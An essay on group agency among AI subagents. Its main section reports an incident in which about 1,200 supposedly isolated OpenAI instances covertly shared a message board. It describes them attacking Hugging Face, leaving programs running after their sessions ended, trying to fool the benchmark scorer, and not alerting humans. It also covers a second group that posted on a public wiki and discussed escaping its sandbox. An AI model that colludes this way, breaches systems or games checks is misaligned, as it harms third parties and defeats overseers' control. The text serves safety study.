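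But a subagent's context contains instructions as well as evidence. If a developer tells the safety subagent to assume that attackers are everywhere, the subagent may assign a higher probability to a flaw even though it has learned nothing about the library. If it still disagrees with the speed subagent after both have read all the evidence, its instructions are having the same effect as a different prior.

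| Why the probabilities differ | What would remove the difference | What applies if nothing removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The instances have seen different evidence | Sharing the evidence | Team theory, once the goals are combined into one |
| Their instructions encourage different assumptions | Using the same instructions for estimates | The impossibility results and Critch's shifting weights |
| They have different weights | Choosing one model to make the estimates | The impossibility results and Critch's shifting weights |
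| The same model happens to answer differently each time | Averaging repeated answers | None of these, because the differences are random errors |

A developer can separate these causes by giving both subagents the same evidence, keeping their different instructions and averaging many answers from each. If their answers still differ, a fresh instance with neutral instructions can estimate the probabilities, and the subagents can supply only the goals. For instances of one model, this largely avoids the obstacle that Hylland and Zeckhauser found. The obstacle is harder to avoid when the instances belong to different owners, who may not agree on whose model should make the estimates.

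### Parts that remain agents

In Harsanyi's theorem, the members affect the group only through their utilities and weights. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wants a theory in which the parts remain agents. His *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) considers superagents composed of subagents, where it is useful to attribute beliefs and goals to both layers. For example, a company may aim to make its employees more loyal, while the employees have goals of their own.

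Kulveit wants the theory to use the same kind of mathematical object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would fail, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also represent goals and beliefs, and describe conflicts between the layers, including cases where the superagent gains agency at its subagents' expense. A superagent can be less powerful than its subagents, as with a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency but less than its members do. Kulveit knows of no theory that meets these requirements and compares the situation to the study of conflict before game theory.

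In *Coalitional agency*, former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo applies a similar idea to the goals within one AI. He treats these goals as subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests. They bargain with another goal, which is to make the whole more systematic. Outside incentives affect their bargaining positions but don't dominate the result. A simple goal acquired early could then keep its influence as the AI became more capable, instead of giving way to one unified goal.

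Ngo acknowledges that each assumption is disputable. Training may change an AI's goals without giving them a chance to bargain, although Ngo thinks AIs could eventually influence their training, for example by choosing the data. It is also unclear what would make a bargain binding. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has less reason to expect its future self to keep its current ones. An instance that reads a predecessor's promise in a log is in a similar position, because it depends on its own successors to honor the promises it writes.

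Such bargains may not fit expected utility, according to arguments by the researcher Scott Garrabrant that Ngo cites. Suppose a human reviewer has one free hour, which the speed subagent and the safety subagent would value equally. An equally weighted sum of their utilities is the same whether the hour goes to either one or is decided by a coin toss. The subagents might insist on the coin toss because it is fair, but strictly preferring it violates the independence condition of expected utility.

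Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) formalize part of this picture in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent by the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, and treat a higher probability as a stronger preference. An outcome's value to the agent is the logarithm of that probability. A member benefits from joining a group if the average value of outcomes to that member is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

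Suppose the two subagents are choosing among three plans, and the group combines their probabilities geometrically with equal weights.

| Plan | Speed subagent | Safety subagent | Geometric combination | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple checkout | 90% | 90% | 91.8% | 90% |
| Fastest checkout | 8% | 2% | 4.1% | 5% |
| Safest checkout | 2% | 8% | 4.1% | 5% |

Each subagent's average value is −0.375 under its own probabilities, −0.360 under the geometric combination and −0.417 under the ordinary average. Both gain from the geometric combination because it gives more probability to the plan they both favor. Lee and colleagues prove that every member can gain in this way when there are at least three outcomes. This is impossible with two outcomes or with ordinary averages. For some collections of agents, no weights make every member better off. The theory is about tendencies inside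 a neural network, so it applies to separate instances only by analogy.

A more basic objection is that the parts of an AI system may not be worth modeling as agents. One reader told Kulveit that a human mind is poorly described as a group of agents, and that the same will be true of the first AIs with human-level general ability. The reader said the components of these AIs will have different abilities and tendencies but little agency. A reader of *Why Subagents?* similarly suspected that Wentworth's argument needs only the requirement of unanimous agreement, not the subagents.

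The objection is weaker for instances that a developer has given separate goals, because they can plan, respond to offers and change their behavior when their instructions change. But it still applies to many components. The web shop's developer could replace the safety subagent with a short program that blocks any change that removes a fraud check. Its veto would contribute to the same kind of incomplete preferences, but the program couldn't agree to give up a fraud check in return for phone codes. That is a reason to use the program if the developer wants a safety rule that the speed subagent can't bargain away.

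## Isolated OpenAI agents on a shared message board

Developers normally decide which instances can communicate and what they should do together. In July 2026, about 1,200 instances that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had given them an orchestrator, a shared memory or a common task, so the incident is evidence of how much unity instances can develop when developers haven't planned for it.

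In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed the events from the messages and from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the instances' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### How the group formed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each instance must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. Each instance had its own task, score and computing budget. Some tasks, 30% to 40% by the test creators' estimate, were impossible because the specified weakness couldn't lead to the flag.

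Tens of thousands of instances ran in parallel and installed software from the same server. On the evening of July 8, an instance that had concluded its task was impossible discovered that it could leave text on this server where others would see it, and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 instances had posted 1,188 messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that none of the company's models had ever solved.

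About ten hours after the first message, a new instance arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, reasoning that it could "take over research." The new instance split the research into several lines of work and assigned them to other instances, which often passed parts on to others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 instances and found that 9 had received work that traced back to it. A sample that small is consistent with a true share of about 17% to 48%, but even 17% would be a large share for one instance among 1,200.

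Still, the successor wasn't an orchestrator in the usual sense, because it hadn't started the other instances and made only about 10% of the assignments. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11, as other coordinators became more active.

The founder didn't start the attack on Hugging Face either. It had asked whether anyone had credentials for the site, hoping to find data from a similar test. Another instance found credentials on July 10, and early the next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Hundreds of instances then dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 instances that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

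### Signs of one agent

The instances soon divided the labor. Some looked for credentials, others tested ways into other systems, and others mainly coordinated. They developed rules for shared resources. A file or project could have an owner, and any instance could veto a plan or ask the others to hold off.

Some instances took these rules seriously. One team kept a shared file that only one member, B, was allowed to change. When the file disappeared and B didn't answer, another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D looked at what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off on changing the file itself.

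Some projects outlasted the instances that worked on them. An instance ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't see how OpenAI scored the answer. On July 9, one instance proposed leaving behind a program that would report to the board after the instance had ended. Several instances near the end of their budgets tried this, and a few attempts produced a signal. The idea then lapsed until the founder's successor read about it, put other instances in charge and told them to recruit volunteers. Early on July 11, after a dozen or more instances had offered help, one volunteer's program sent back part of the command that ran the scorer. The volunteer had ended by then, but other instances could read the result on the board.

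Many projects depended on instances that risked failing their own tasks. One instance volunteered to test whether it could trigger a reset of its virtual computer, knowing that it might crash for good. It never reported back. Others posted warnings not to repeat the test, so the group learned from the mistake even though the instance that made it was gone.

These sacrifices are weaker evidence of unity than they first appear, because many volunteers believed they could no longer pass. Recruiters looked for instances with little budget left, and one volunteer reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An instance that expected to fail had little to lose, so even slight concern for the others was enough reason to volunteer, though a selfish instance would still have had none.

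Resets sometimes returned an instance's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues found one instance reasoning about messages it had sent but did not remember.

### Signs of many agents

The instances also interfered with each other's work. One asked another to hold off, then discovered that it had overwritten a shared repository anyway. The first instance's next job would have run the wrong code. Another complained that a group member was blocking a queue every few minutes and ignoring requests to pause. OpenAI concluded that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence." The veto rules could also be ineffective. One instance announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

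The instances also duplicated work, which the founder's successor complained about while assigning tasks. Two of them separately invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the practice spread only after others copied the second one's example.

On July 13, an instance accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unintended action. Another worried that someone might be doing this on purpose. Some instances then began signing messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 had signed 429 messages. At least one instance accepted a signed order without checking the signature.

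Only a few instances traded favors. For example, one offered to watch over another's files if the other did the same for it. Most instances shared what they found without asking for anything in return, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding.

Some instances were reluctant to run experiments that put their own tasks at risk. One had promised to run an experiment that would probably end its chances of passing, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing left to lose and that the results would "save hundreds." The reluctant instance reasoned that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but fairness favored going ahead. Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm whether it ran the experiment. The instance that had first proposed the scoring experiments planned an ambitious one, then decided the risk to its own task was too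 high and removed its program minutes before submitting.

At least one instance refused to join the attack after it noticed signs of another instance's intrusion and judged them malicious. Many others recognized that the attack was outside their task but continued. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

Disagreement between instances doesn't explain every inconsistency. One instance asked on the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, using an account it had no right to use. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first obeyed. The veto apparently came from the same instance that found the way into Hugging Face's servers. Forbidding a polite email while permitting the break-in is hard to reconcile with a single set of values, but any conflict in values here would be within one instance.

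Human organizations also have quarrels, signatures and reluctant members. These features are strong evidence that the 1,200 instances were not a single mind, but weaker evidence that they did not form a group agent.

### A shared mistake about scoring

Within hours of the first message, instances on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the instances could have submitted these flags for full marks.

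The agents didn't believe this would work. Some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. They called an instance "poisoned" once it had seen its flag by the shortcut, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. Much of their work over the following days, including most of the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn about or fool a check that OpenAI wasn't running. According to OpenAI, this work did not improve their scores.

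The instances were largely consistent about this. If the scorer had read transcripts, it would have made sense to hold back the flag, keep newcomers from seeing it and look for a way to hide how they had obtained it. Comparing their messages would not have revealed the error, because the messages agreed. Some instances probably drew the same conclusion from the paper because they had the same weights. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Others learned the belief from the board, and the founder told its successor about it.

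The board did correct some other errors. When instances began to experience unexplained resets, one theory was that a shortage of memory caused them. That theory lost support after other instances reported resets without any shortage. Another instance predicted when the next wave of resets would come, and others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. These errors could be corrected because instances survived resets and could report what they had seen. Submitting an answer, however, ended an instance, and in the experiments whose outcome Wijk and colleagues could trace, the others never learned whether a flag had passed.

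The mistake also made sacrifices seem smaller than they were. A "poisoned" volunteer thought it was giving up nothing, but it could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. The message to the reluctant instance appears to have included an instruction to submit a deliberately wrong answer instead of that flag.

### How the group fares under the criteria of agency

On List and Pettit's account, a group agent must have beliefs and goals of its own and act on them. Saying that the group believed the scorer read transcripts and wanted to fool the scorer explains why hundreds of instances kept working for days when they already had the right answer. But each instance also held that belief and wanted to pass, so the individuals' beliefs and goals may be enough to explain the behavior, as with List's striking workers.

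The instances' reasons for joining the attack help distinguish between the two explanations. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 instances gave in their reasoning during the hour when joining peaked. An instance could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the labels closely.

| Reason for joining the attack | Instances out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
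| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because another instance assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help peers or the collective | 21 |

Almost all of the agents in the attack had a reason connected with their own task, so it looks more like the work of many agents with similar aims than of one group agent. The scoring experiments fit a group agent better, because they were useless to the volunteers who ran them and make sense only as part of the group's project.

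The evidence is also mixed under Arbel and colleagues' criterion. Through the board, one instance's discoveries could combine with another's plans, as the beliefs and desires of a single thinker do. But many instances cared which of them passed. They all wanted a trick that would work for everyone, and the reluctant volunteer also wanted to use its own remaining budget. The instances showed some of Rovane's commitment to rational unity by trying to settle conflicts with holds, vetoes and signatures, but they applied these unevenly.

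Nobody has applied the causal test to the group. An experimenter could tell a few instances that the scorer checks only the flag. The group would be behaving more like one agent if the rest then abandoned the attack and submitted their flags, and more like a crowd if only the instances that were told did so.

Two unplanned interruptions provide some evidence, though weaker evidence than an experiment would. On July 6, OpenAI rebuilt the server and erased an earlier message board. By July 8, instances in the new test had set up two more boards, and the founder of the larger one didn't know about the other. Because the old messages were gone, the tendency to form a group must have come from the weights and the situation. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the instances stopped at the same time for unknown reasons, including all 11 that an AI model had identified as the attack's main coordinators.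 Activity fell sharply, but another instance was coordinating work by July 13.

Shared state could also connect instances of different models. OpenAI reports that on July 19, instances of another unreleased model found material that earlier instances had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. In a sense they continued the earlier work, but they didn't need to share the earlier instances' goals to use what those instances had left.

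### Where the cooperation came from

ExploitGym scored each instance on its own task. When one instance blocked another's work, no common score fell, so the premise that instances share their losses doesn't hold for the group as a whole. Instances could still benefit from cooperating, because a trick that fooled the scorer would have helped every instance with an impossible task, and an instance that found one lost little by sharing it. This can explain why instances exchanged information, but not why they ran experiments that could only help others.

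The weights didn't change during the test, so any trained tendency to cooperate came from earlier training. OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other instances. In some training tasks, a model could start subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. In rare cases, instances without this tool improvised other channels, and training reinforced the habit. During one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other instances, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from training with the official tool.

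That account is plausible, partly because training on separate scores would not obviously teach instances to share information. Suppose one instance posts the answer to a test question and another reads it. The reader's score goes up, so training reinforces reading the board, but the instance that posted the answer gains nothing. Training on separate scores should therefore favor taking information more than giving it. On a shared task, a useful report improves the result for every instance involved, so a model could learn to help any instance it meets.

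A model trained this way might also treat a stranger's message as an instruction. OpenAI describes an instance that recognized it shouldn't run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another instance then told it to proceed and gave it six minutes.

Wijk and colleagues did not study how the behavior arose in training, so the explanation rests on OpenAI's analysis of its own training runs. Even if correct, the explanation covers why the instances were cooperative but not why they would become coherent as a group. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that training penalized large groups of instances for contradicting or obstructing one another.

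The instances fixed some problems themselves. They introduced signatures after the impersonation, and mailboxes when the main list of messages grew too long. These fixes took hours, far less time than retraining a model, but they addressed only problems the instances could detect.

In the strongest response to the incident, OpenAI stopped training the research model, locked away its weights and began to isolate instances more strictly. It also plans to train its models to better resist messages from channels they can't verify. If this works, later instances will be less likely to form an unauthorized group, whether or not such a group would have become more coherent over time.

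### A separate group on a public wiki

Another group of OpenAI instances had already used a public website in a similar way. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on an almost abandoned German-language wiki, most of them from late May to late June 2026. The instances had to search online for answers to a series of questions, usually five. In one example, they had almost 16 minutes for the first question and about a minute for a later one. OpenAI had meant them to only read the web, but they found a way to post, asked one another for answers and pooled the results.

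This kind of cooperation requires less unity than the projects on the July board. Each instance can benefit from a list of answers without following a plan or giving anything up. Yet some posts suggest that instances cared about the shared record itself. When the site's administrator began deleting pages, one instance noticed the order of the deletions and made a backup page that would last longer.

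The number of instances involved is unclear. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 self-chosen names, but one instance could have used several. Only three posts described the group as a swarm. The researchers who found the posts had no access to the instances' reasoning, so they can't tell whether an instance that posted an answer wanted to help others or was keeping notes for itself. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication often began with an instance's notes to itself, which other instances then came across.

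The researchers believe the wiki group was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face. If so, instances formed at least two such groups, on different tasks, within a few months. There may have been more. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who say they have traced likely activity by AI agents to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and much of the evidence is unconfirmed. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki incident, and *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks.

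### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13. This excluded both the message boards that instances had used during training in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

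Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These instances made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the instance they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The agents may therefore have been less unified than the report suggests, especially in the events the investigators couldn't check against the transcripts.

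The transcripts also come almost entirely from instances that used the board. They leave out most of the tens of thousands of instances that ran the same test, so they provide little evidence about why some joined and others worked alone. OpenAI found that instances were more likely to join when it let them reason longer.
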